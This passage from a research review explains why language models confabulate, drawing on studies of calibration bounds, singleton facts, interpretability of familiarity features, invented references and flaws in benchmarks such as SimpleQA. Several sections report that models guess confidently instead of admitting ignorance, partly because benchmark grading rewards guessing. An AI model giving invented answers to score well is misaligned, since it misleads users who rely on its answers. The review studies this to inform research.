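where the part in brackets counts valid statements that the model rejects and the fraction counts errors that it accepts. The model gives every accepted error a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the fraction is no larger than the probability that the model produces one of them. The part in brackets is at most $\delta$ more than the probability that the model produces a statement below the threshold. Valid statements can account for only $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that probability, because each has at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and everything else below the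 threshold is false. Adding the pieces and rearranging gives the inequality.

If birthdays have a singleton rate of 20%, about 20% of questions concern people who are missing from the training text. For these people, a model can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the true ones, which make up half the items about missing people. It therefore misjudges 10% of the whole test, even if it makes no mistakes about anyone else. Doubling this gives an error rate of 20%, less about 0.5% and $\delta$.

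Kalai and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that uses the singleton rate directly and allows for sampling error. For a billion birthday statements, it puts the error rate of any calibrated base model at 18.9% or more. They describe an algorithm that keeps the rate to about 20%, so the bound is nearly exact.

The same inequality covers errors that have nothing to do with rare facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered either two or three when asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled out the word and found the correct answer, one. A better model can count letters by applying a rule, but it cannot use reasoning to work out a birthday that the training text leaves out.

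In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that cleaner training text would not solve the problem. Their proofs already assume text that contains no false statements and may include many admissions of ignorance.

### How a model can escape the theorem

The theorem's bound applies only to calibrated base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that it is easy to build a model that never errs: give it a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and have it reply "I don't know" to everything else. Such a model is badly calibrated because it rarely produces the new statements that are common in real text, but this wouldn't bother its users. In OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

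Post-training seems to worsen calibration. OpenAI found that the base GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that the post-trained model was less so. Both papers by Kalai and his coauthors cite this finding.

Miscalibration alone does not prevent errors, though. In the theory paper *Innovation* (May 2026), Das and Srivastava asked what makes errors unavoidable in Kalai and Vempala's setting. Their answer is innovation, the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training text. A model that never innovates cannot err, because the setting assumes that all training statements are true, but one that does innovate almost certainly errs, whether or not it is calibrated. If it spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of them are false, because most plausible statements are false. If it concentrates it on one, it has no way of selecting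 a true one.

The size of the effect depends on how rare true statements are among those the model hasn't seen. If at most one in 1,000 of them could be true, Das and Srivastava's bound implies that, with 95% probability, at least 98% of what the model produces beyond its training text is false. Miscalibration helps only if it keeps the model from making new claims, as abstaining does.

Their experiment is less convincing than the mathematics. They trained simple models, which choose each word from the few words before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. They had people and language models judge whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts that failed closely tracked the share that was new, but judging whether a text makes sense as a review reveals little about whether a factual claim is true.

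The theorem does not predict scores on a test of low-salience facts either. A singleton rate of 20% implies 20% errors only if subjects are asked about roughly as often as the training text covers them. Someone who asks about unadvertised dedications is asking mostly about facts missing from the training text. A model that always answers could get nearly all of these questions wrong, even if the singleton rate for dedications as a whole were low.

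### Experiments that vary the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how many training facts were singletons, which they call monofacts. They took film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated some records more than others, drew 10,000 for each training set, and trained models that predict each item from the one before it. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the models' output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

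The error rate rose with the singleton rate, as the theory predicts, but was only half as high. This is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also grew with the singleton rate. Models this simple can also easily make errors by joining the first half of one true record to the second half of another. The experiment therefore supports the link between singletons and errors but doesn't show that the two rates are equal.

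Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on text with fewer singletons again made fewer false statements and learned faster.

The researchers also tried miscalibrating a model on purpose. With the singleton rate at about 28%, they repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times late in the training of the small T5 model. False statements in its free writing fell by about 40%. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, the same late repetition increased false statements. Repeating biographies early in training reduced them, but only by 8% to 10%.

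Even the 40% reduction would not help much with closed-book questions. Miao and Kearns separately tested whether the models could complete a prompt such as a person's name followed by "birthday is". Accuracy stayed at about the same level after the repetition, while ordinary training kept improving it slowly. Their explanation is that repetition makes a model overconfident about the repeated biographies, so it writes about those more often and about uncertain subjects less. A model can't avoid subjects it doesn't know in this way when it is asked a specific question, such as who a book is dedicated to.

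Removing singletons from training text would have a drawback as well. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models on datasets with different singleton rates. They then asked the models for chemical formulas with given properties or for changes to DNA sequences with given effects. They counted a discovery when a model exactly reproduced an answer in a test set more recent than its training data. Models trained on more singletons made more discoveries, in both fields and in both families of models they tried.

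This does not contradict Kalai and Vempala, because they assume that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, whereas chemistry has regularities that make some unseen formulas more likely than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues calculate that if a model's best candidates each have an even chance of being true, it will produce on average one false statement for every discovery. Birthdays have no such regularities, and dedications have few, other than that many are to spouses and parents.

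### How grading rewards a guess

During post-training, developers can teach a model to abstain instead of making up birthdays. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have too little reason to do this. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has a probability $q$ of being right, guessing earns $q$ points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better whenever $q$ is above zero. On 365 questions about strangers' birthdays, answering with random dates earns about one point in total, and the other 364 answers are false but score the same as abstentions. Penalties for wrong answers would remove this incentive to guess.

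The researchers checked ten popular benchmarks, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate responses from 1 to 10, and under its instructions a decent response with made-up details may still score higher than "I don't know".

Their 2026 paper gives an example of how this affects a ranking. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than the newer GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was lower because of this caution. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, it was the more accurate of the two.

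Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, four leading models of 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models, because some of the discarded answers were right. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore leave the safeguard out.

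These results show that common scoring methods penalize caution, but not that this is why particular models guess. To establish that, someone would have to post-train the same model under two grading schemes and compare the results. In a talk about the paper he wrote with Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala blames post-training itself, which he says penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as an error. That would be a more direct cause than leaderboards, but the leading developers publish few details of how they reward their models.

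There is also some evidence that companies can resist the pressure. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5-mini both often declined to answer questions on SimpleQA, even though their makers compete on the usual benchmarks.

Models also don't simply follow the incentives a question sets. In another part of the 2026 experiment, the prompt offered 75% or 90% of the credit for abstaining, but all four models still gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored higher by never answering. Training may have made guessing a habit, or the models may be poor at judging how likely they are to be right.

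### Errors that models learn from themselves

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found that post-training can also add errors by reinforcing false claims in a model's reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely, and the reward usually depends only on the final answer. In the paper's illustration, a model correctly answers "Mount Everest" after reasoning that the mountain is in Arizona. Because the final answer is right, training also reinforces the claim about Arizona.

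The researchers trained six open models on questions from TriviaQA and from a set about stories and articles. They collected false statements from reasoning that had led to correct answers, and made each one an option in a four-choice question. They then compared how often a model chose the false statement before and after the training step that rewarded it. The rate rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, but by only 0.17 points for false statements the models made about questions outside the training set.

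Models remembered false statements about as well when they had corrected them later in the same reasoning as when they had not, with a difference of at most 0.18 points. The effect was strongest on questions that a model seldom answered correctly, which suggests that it especially affects obscure facts. Models also became 7.23% less likely, on average, to abstain on the false statements they had been rewarded for.

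This adds to the grading argument more than it competes with it, since both describe rewards that depend only on whether the final answer is right. But the effect is too small to account for most confabulation, and base models make things up before any reinforcement learning. Atmakuru and Goyal also point out that choosing a false statement from a list of four doesn't mean a model would generate it unprompted. They did find that the probability of generating the false statements rose after the reward, which makes the result harder to dismiss as an artifact of the multiple-choice format.

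Post-training on unfamiliar facts may also teach models to answer when they don't know. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on new information first reduced its false statements, then increased them. A plausible explanation is that a model trained to give answers it has no basis for learns to do the same on other questions. Unlike the grading argument, this explanation would apply even if every test rewarded abstention.

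These errors can reasonably be called "guesses", since a student who writes down a date in an exam without knowing it is not hallucinating. The word suits the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. But it suggests that a model detects that it doesn't know the answer and gives one anyway, which depends on whether it has internal signals of what is familiar. "Guess" also doesn't fit a false statement that training has reinforced, which is closer to a mistaken memory. "Confabulation" covers both because it describes the answer without specifying the cause.

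Repeating the question showed that those birthdays were guesses, but it works less well for dedications. A model that knows nothing about a novel may name the author's spouse every time because that is the best guess.

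## Why a well-known subject invites errors about its minor details

When asked who a novel is dedicated to, a model is more likely to guess the author's spouse if the novel is familiar. A model trained to admit ignorance will often reply that it doesn't know the book if the title appears nowhere in its training text. If the training text discusses the novel at length, the model usually answers, even though those discussions leave out the dedication. The subject is then popular but the fact is nearly absent from the training text, and the subject's popularity seems to have more influence on whether the model answers.

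Experiments on the internals of several models support this explanation, but it is less clear how many errors the explanation accounts for. Whether models confabulate most on low-salience facts depends heavily on how well they abstain.

### How a model registers a familiar name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of familiarity inside Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the models for details of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two details right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

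They then examined the model's internal activity at the last token of each name. This activity is a long list of numbers that means little on its own, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites the list as a sum of a few "features" from a much larger stock. Each feature got a score,

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}},$$

where $f$ is the share of known or unknown subjects for which the feature was active. Some features scored highly for all four kinds of subject. One was active on LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another on "Wilson Brown", a player who does not exist, and "20 Angry Men".

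To find out whether these features affect answers, the researchers changed them while the model was running. If $x$ is the model's activity and $d$ is the direction that represents a feature, they replaced $x$ with $x + \alpha d$, where a larger $\alpha$ makes the feature stronger. Strengthening the unknown-subject feature made the smaller Gemma model decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing that feature from the model's weights made it decline far less often.

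Strengthening the known-subject feature had a smaller effect, though it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown. All these effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

The same features affect recall. When a model retrieves a detail, components called attention heads carry information from the subject's name to where the answer will appear. Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and that strengthening the unknown-subject feature reduces their attention even to a known name.

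The researchers sorted subjects, not individual facts. A novel counts as known if the model can give its author and year, whether or not it can name the dedicatee. A feature that tracks this kind of familiarity cannot indicate that the model lacks a particular detail, such as the dedicatee.

A model can also get facts wrong about a familiar subject. A follow-up on the smaller Gemma model, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, found that steering still worked in Arabic on a question about the Eiffel Tower. The model confidently placed the tower in Dubai.

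Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that was generally more active before wrong answers than before right ones. When one wrong answer was compared with one right answer, the feature was more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. So the model has some information about whether it can answer a particular question, but not enough to prevent most mistakes.

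### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model out of 30 million features and identified which features contributed to the first word of a response. They tested the result by strengthening or weakening those features in the real model.

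The researchers began with a made-up name. When Haiku continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologized and replied that it could find no record of such a person. The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which the chat format activates. Haiku therefore declines by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen this tendency.

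A familiar name has the opposite effect. "Michael Jordan" activates features for known subjects and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replies "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed these features during the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

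Haiku can also make this mistake without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that other people wrote. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, it answered that it could not confidently name one. Karpathy's name had activated several of the same known-subject features as Jordan's, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Haiku declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

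A model could make the same kind of error when asked about the dedication of *The Consuming Fire*, since Scalzi and the novel are both probably familiar enough to weaken its refusal to answer. Nobody seems to have traced this for a dedication.

The circuit is also only part of the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues had to make changes that were very large compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. They estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from these successes.

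### Where the wrong answer comes from

A model that answers without knowing the fact can draw on what is typical of the attribute or on what it associates with the subject. Guessing that a novel is dedicated to the author's spouse uses both, because novels are often dedicated to spouses and the spouse's name comes from what the model has learned about the author.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated these sources by experiment. They gave two small open models 12,293 sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They then blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They called a wrong answer associated if it depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, and unassociated otherwise. Their example of an associated error is "Chicago" for Obama's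 birthplace. An unassociated error is "Portland" for the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom the model has no information.

In Llama 3, the larger of the two models, 84% of the wrong answers were unassociated, the kind that is easier to catch. Detection methods based on the model's internal activity ranked an unassociated error as more suspicious than a correct answer 86% to 93% of the time, but an associated error only 48% to 69% of the time. When trained to decline, the model did so for 82% of the unassociated errors but only 33% of the associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal activity mostly reflects whether it is drawing on something it has learned about the subject, and much less whether the result is true.

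Wrong answers might also tend to be famous ones. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models, all now old, to name the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover a person or place. Between 40% and 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the right ones.

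That range is weak evidence, because about half would be more popular even if fame made no difference. The results also varied by subject. For the basketball questions, ChatGPT's typical wrong city was covered in 186 editions, against 75 for the right one, and it repeated the same few cities so often that only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct. For films, its typical wrong director was less famous than the right one (5 editions against 21). Models seem to give famous answers most often when they have the least information about a subject, as with basketball players.

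### When common knowledge displaces rare knowledge

A model can also give a common answer even when its training text contained the right one, as in the example of the red and blue shoes. Zhang, Li and colleagues studied this in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) by training models from scratch on sequences of random tokens. Each dataset contained pairs of "facts" that shared most of their tokens but had different answers, and one version appeared 2 to 100 times as often as the other.

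They counted how often the wording of the rare fact produced the common fact's answer. They then divided this by how often the model gave that answer correctly. The resulting rate rose with the logarithm of the imbalance $P$:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c},$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the results. Going from 2 to 1 up to 10 to 1 therefore adds as many errors as going from 10 to 1 up to 50 to 1. The rate also rose when the two facts shared more of their wording. Questions about a book's author and its dedicatee share the title and differ in little else, which is the situation where this kind of error should be common. In the paper's own example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea named Kim Jong Un.

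The error rate also rose with model size, which seems to conflict with larger models' better scores on PopQA. But the experiment measured only one kind of error on a small artificial dataset, so it does not show that larger models make more factual errors overall.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked for such shortcuts in commercial models. Each of their 2,925 questions described two similar scientists in terms that fit both, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. With web search turned off, eight setups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models had error rates from 2.50% to 37.23%. Many of the errors occurred even though the model had correctly answered separate questions about the facts it needed. The researchers argue that a strong association can outweigh the deciding fact. For example, when a question describes a scientist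 who did *not* formulate special relativity, a model may still choose Einstein over Enrico Fermi because the question mentions that theory.

These results alone don't show that frequency in the training text caused the errors. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When the Wrong Key Wins* by training three existing models further on 50 pairs of invented people. They varied how often a fact shared by both people in a pair appeared with one of them, then swapped the two people. They measured how far this shifted the model's preference between the two, using the average log-probability per token of each name.

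| Model | Shift at lowest imbalance | Shift at middle level | Shift at highest imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.131 | 0.232 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.064 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.013 | 0.095 | 0.564 |

The preference grew with exposure in all three models, but by very different amounts, and the measure does not show how often a model would change its answer. Tong and colleagues also found that associations between people and keywords were about as strong in questions a model got right as in those it got wrong. A strong association therefore leads to an error only if it outweighs the other evidence in the question.

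In both 2026 studies, the model chooses between two people. The results are good evidence that a frequent association can override a fact the model has stored. They are weaker evidence about dedications, where the model must produce a name itself and may have no stored fact to override.

### Invented references

Models can get details wrong even when the subject is familiar, and bibliographic details are the best-studied case. Three chatbots invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, and those titles suggest that the models had learned his field but not the real title.

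In an earlier study, *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, including Kalai, asked six models for five existing titles on each of 200 computer-science topics. They counted a title as invented if a Bing search for the exact title found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99. The share of invented titles was 46.8% for GPT-4, 59.6% for ChatGPT and 66.2% for the largest Llama 2 model. Many of the invented titles combined parts of real ones.

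The researchers then tested whether a model's answers could reveal that a title was invented. In three separate conversations, they asked the model who wrote the paper, then compared the lists of authors. If a model has learned about a real paper, it should name roughly the same people each time. For GPT-4, this check ranked a real title above an invented one about 88% of the time. Asking directly whether the paper existed worked equally well for GPT-4 but less well for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model.

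The check failed when an invented title resembled a famous one, because the model's answers were consistent but based on the real book. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, then all three times named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real textbook *Introduction to Operations Research*. It also twice credited an invented title about exploratory data analysis to John Tukey, who wrote the classic book on the subject.

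*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) later compared references by how often other papers cite them. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer-science topics and checked all 100 records on Google Scholar. Nineteen of the papers did not exist. Niimi's average scores imply that 17 records were completely correct and 64 described a real paper with some details wrong. A typical partly wrong record had the right title, first author and year, but plausible invented details elsewhere. For a paper on a method called Mega, GPT-4.1 gave the wrong coauthors and conference.

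Among the 81 real papers, records matched the true details more closely when the paper had more citations. The correlation with the logarithm of the citation count was 0.75, and records of papers with more than about 1,000 citations were nearly word for word. Niimi also compared records above and below the median citation count, but that comparison is less useful because it included the invented papers, which nobody can have cited and which therefore fall in the low group.

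The prompt included an instruction to leave a field empty if unsure, so GPT-4.1 could abstain on individual details, although Niimi writes that the prompt effectively ruled out "I don't know" as a response.

Some details of a paper are also harder to get right than others. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reviews research in which models get titles right most often and DOIs, the codes that identify papers, least often. Volume and page numbers cause trouble for all models. Fact frequency could explain this pattern, since people mention a paper's title much more often than its DOI. But a long code is also harder to reproduce than a title made of ordinary words, and these results don't separate the two causes.

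Invented references still appear in published papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 in the 2025 proceedings of a leading computing-education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. One of these references listed prominent scholars in the field as coauthors of a paper they never wrote. The researchers counted only references they could prove were invented, so the true numbers are probably higher.

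### Do models confabulate most on obscure facts?

All this explains how errors about minor details arise, but not whether they are more common than errors about obscure subjects. The rate of wrong answers depends on how often a model answers and on how often its answers are wrong:

$$\text{wrong-answer rate} = \text{share answered} \times \text{share of those answers that are wrong}.$$

As a subject becomes more familiar, a model should answer more of the questions about it and get a smaller share of those answers wrong. The share of all questions answered wrongly can therefore be highest for moderately familiar subjects. Suppose a model answers 5% of questions about unknown subjects and gets 95% of those answers wrong, answers 80% about moderately familiar subjects and gets 60% wrong, and answers every question about famous subjects and gets 10% wrong. It then answers about 5%, 48% and 10%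 of all questions wrongly.

The *Head-to-Tail* results show no such peak, since GPT-4's wrong-answer rate fell steadily as subjects became more obscure and Llama 2's rose. But the most popular third included many subjects on which GPT-4 did badly, so a peak might appear if researchers separated the most famous subjects from the rest.

A model that never abstains errs most often on obscure subjects. When Cheang and colleagues had Llama 3 complete every sentence, it got 95% wrong for the least popular subjects and 48% wrong for the most popular. Almost all the errors about the least popular subjects were unassociated, but associated errors accounted for 14 of the 48 percentage points for the most popular.

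This matters because models can learn to abstain on unassociated errors much more easily than on associated ones. Cheang and colleagues achieved refusal rates of 82% and 33%, respectively. Applying these rates to the least and most popular subjects gives a rough estimate, which ignores any correct answers the model would also withhold and combines rates from separate training runs. The wrong-answer rate drops to about 18% for the least popular subjects and 16% for the most popular, so the large gap nearly disappears. If the model declined 95% of unassociated errors, the rates would be about 5% and 11%, and the model would make more errors on popular subjects than on obscure ones.

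Models differ widely in how often they abstain, both on SimpleQA and on other benchmarks. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B described the same share of subjects correctly, but Llama was wrong on 30.00% and Gemma, which almost never abstained, was wrong on 58.67%. A ranking of subjects by wrong-answer rate therefore depends on how often the model abstains as well as on what it knows.

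Some evidence seems to contradict any link between popularity and errors. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models on SNOMED CT, a catalog that gives each medical concept a numerical code, and estimated how common each concept is from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. The correlation between a concept's frequency and invented codes was only −0.04, so models were almost as likely to invent a code for a common concept as for a rare one.

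Models may make errors about the minor details of a well-known subject because text that mentions the subject often leaves those details out. Doctors write about common conditions constantly but rarely include the catalog code, so the number of times a condition is mentioned is a poor measure of how often its code appears. The study did not measure the codes' frequency in training text, so this explanation remains a guess.

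*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) gives the most encouraging contrary result, though it tests only one subject. Monperrus, a software researcher who is not widely known, asked 33 models for a biography of himself and marked every false statement. Thirteen models made no errors, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The others made between one and at least ten. Newer models were not always better, since Gemini 2.0 Flash made no errors and Gemini 3 Pro made four.

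Many of the errors were about minor details of the kind that suit a test of obscure facts. Models dated the doctorate to 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008. They also gave its subject as genetic algorithms, debugging or program analysis, when it was model-driven software engineering.

The thirteen clean results show that a model can write about a little-known person without making things up. They don't show that it can get the details right, because it can leave them out of a biography, for example by mentioning the research field but not the dissertation. GPT-5 nano, one of the thirteen, wrote the shortest response of all, an eighth the length of the longest. A direct question about one detail, like those on SimpleQA, doesn't let the model write about something else. GPT-4o mini, also one of the thirteen, rarely abstained on SimpleQA and got most of the questions wrong.

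## Choosing the facts and estimating how often they were seen

A direct question about one detail measures memory poorly if the answer key is wrong or the answer is easy to guess. To test whether errors depend on rarity, researchers must also estimate how often each fact appears in the training text, which most developers keep private. The usual substitutes, such as Wikipedia page views, separate famous subjects from obscure ones quite well but barely work for ranking the obscure ones.

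### What a usable question needs

A question needs exactly one correct answer, or graders will mark true answers wrong. Wei and colleagues did not let SimpleQA's writers ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. The writers had to ask which city or which company, and to replace "when" with "what year" or "what date". Likewise, if a book is dedicated to three people, a question about the dedication has to ask for all three.

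Some faults survive careful checking. Wei and colleagues estimated that 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty after having a third person answer 1,000 of the finished questions. An automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong, and the researchers reviewed all 56 by hand. The grader was wrong on 15 and the third person on 13, which left 28 questions with real faults.

Each answer should come from a primary source, such as the book itself if the question is about its dedication, because databases and web pages contain errors and copy them from one another. Li took facts about obscure subjects from Wikidata and checked them against other web pages, and between 33% and 46% failed the check. Wikidata may have been right in some of these cases, but if a third of an answer key were wrong, a model that remembered every fact correctly would score only 67%.

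The value should also stay the same over time, or newer models will be marked wrong for giving the current answer. SimpleQA's writers could not ask who Meredith's partner is in the television series *Grey's Anatomy*, but they could ask who her partner was in season 13. A later edition of a book can carry a new dedication, so the question should name the edition. Every fact should predate the training cutoff of every model in the comparison. Wei and colleagues required answers that people could find by the end of 2023.

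The value should be hard to guess. If someone who doesn't know a fact would guess it correctly with probability $p$, a correct answer carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. A founding year among 500 equally likely years carries about 9 bits. If a quarter of the novelists in a library dedicated their book to a spouse, a model that knows the spouses' names can always answer with the spouse and be right for one novel in four, so a correct answer that names a spouse carries only 2 bits. Over 200 questions of each kind, a model that remembers none of the answers would on average guess 50 dedications correctly, but fewer than one founding year.

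The number of bits also determines how much a correct answer should raise the estimated chance that the model remembers the fact, because each bit doubles the odds. If the chance was 10% beforehand (odds of 1 to 9), a correct 2-bit answer raises the odds to 4 to 9, or 31%. A correct 9-bit answer raises them to about 500 to 9, or 98%.

These figures depend on what the guesser knows. Most museums' founding years are fairly recent, so a sensible guess does better than 1 in 500. Guessing that a book is dedicated to the author's spouse only works if the model knows the spouse's name, which is more likely for a famous author. Li left machine-learning researchers out of a set of questions about people's research fields because where they publish makes their field too easy to predict. An easy way to measure how guessable dedications are is to have someone guess the dedicatee from the author's biography,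 without knowing which book the question is about.

Finally, each question should clearly identify a single subject. Li found that about 12% of the harder Wikidata questions used a bare name such as "Putnam", which could be a place in any of several states, or "Madonna and Child", the title of many paintings. Li added another detail to these questions, such as a year or a country. For questions about researchers, Li also searched a catalog of scholarly work for other authors with exactly the same name and at least 100 citations. A final check flagged 89 of the 1,400 questions, 59 of them because of shared names.

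Removing those 89 changed Li's main estimates for individual leading models by less than 5%, so a few ambiguous names have little effect on an average. They matter more when someone examines individual errors, because an apparent confabulation may be a true statement about someone else.

### Choosing questions that models get wrong

SimpleQA's question writers saw answers to each draft question from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. They could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. Such a rule keeps a test hard enough to be useful for a few years, but makes comparisons between models less fair.

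Suppose models A and B each answer 400 of 1,000 questions correctly. Both get the same 250 right, and each gets another 150 that the other misses. If a researcher keeps only the 600 questions that A missed, B gets 150 of them right, or 25%, and A gets none. B then looks much more knowledgeable than A, although they did equally well on the full set. The gap is smaller in practice because models' answers are partly random, so A would get some of the 600 right on a second attempt.

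SimpleQA's rule was milder than this, and GPT-4o still answered 38.2% of the questions correctly. As a check, Wei and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, which played no part in the selection. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 28.9% correctly. This shows that the questions are hard for models in general, but GPT-4o's lead might have been larger on questions that weren't selected this way.

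Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured such effects with 18 models and four sets of language-understanding questions. They used each model to remove the questions that were easy for it. On one set, about whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of the models depended on which model was the filter, and a model's scores fell most when it shared its pretraining with the filter.

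The filtered sets also contained more questions on which the human annotators had disagreed. The same probably happens with obscure facts, which none of the four sets covers, because a model that knows the truth will be marked wrong when the answer key is faulty. If 3% of 1,000 answer keys are faulty and a model correctly answers 80% of the questions with sound keys, it will be marked wrong on 194 of those questions and on all 30 with faulty keys. Keeping only the questions marked wrong raises the share of faulty keys from 3% to 13%.

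Choosing questions that a model answered correctly causes the opposite bias. Li sorted questions into seven levels of difficulty and put a question in the sixth if Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered it correctly and a weaker model didn't. Gemini 3 models scored up to 94% on that level, while the best model from any other company scored 72.2%. Li therefore left the Gemini 3 family out of the main comparison.

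In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000 to fix its flaws. Many of the questions they removed were repetitive. For example, 119 questions were about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. They kept only one question for each source page, removed near-duplicates, reduced the share of questions about dates and people, and corrected or dropped questions where sources disagreed. They also added a range of acceptable answers for numbers that might differ slightly between reasonable sources.

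They still selected for questions that models got wrong. When several questions shared a source page, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed. Finally, they discarded 73 questions that the leading models all got right. This lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 58.4 to 55.6, on a scale that combines its accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on those it attempted.

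On the repaired set, GPT-4o lost 3.5 points compared with the original, Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4, while o4-mini gained 2.9. Selection bias could explain the losses, since GPT-4o was one of the three selecting models and the two Claude models are successors of another. But the newer Gemini models also had a predecessor among the three, and their scores hardly changed. The repairs altered the set in so many other ways that we can't tell from the scores whether selection bias caused the losses.

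### Drawing from a catalog instead

A random draw from a catalog or archive avoids these biases because no model's answers affect the choice of facts. It also limits the influence of the question writer's habits, which presumably explain why one test has 119 questions about Colombian municipalities. Li found that models cannot reliably write questions beyond their own knowledge, so asking a model to write the questions does not replace a random draw. If every item in the catalog has a known chance of selection, the error rate on the sample can be used to estimate the error rate for the whole catalog.

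Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, sorted Wikipedia pages into ten groups by how closely links connect each page to the rest of the encyclopedia, then drew 500 pages from each group. A language model wrote one question from a random section of each page and a separate answer key, which was correct 97.2% of the time in a sample they checked. They drew only from 44,754 articles that Wikipedia's editors had marked as good, so even the hardest group covers subjects with well-written articles.

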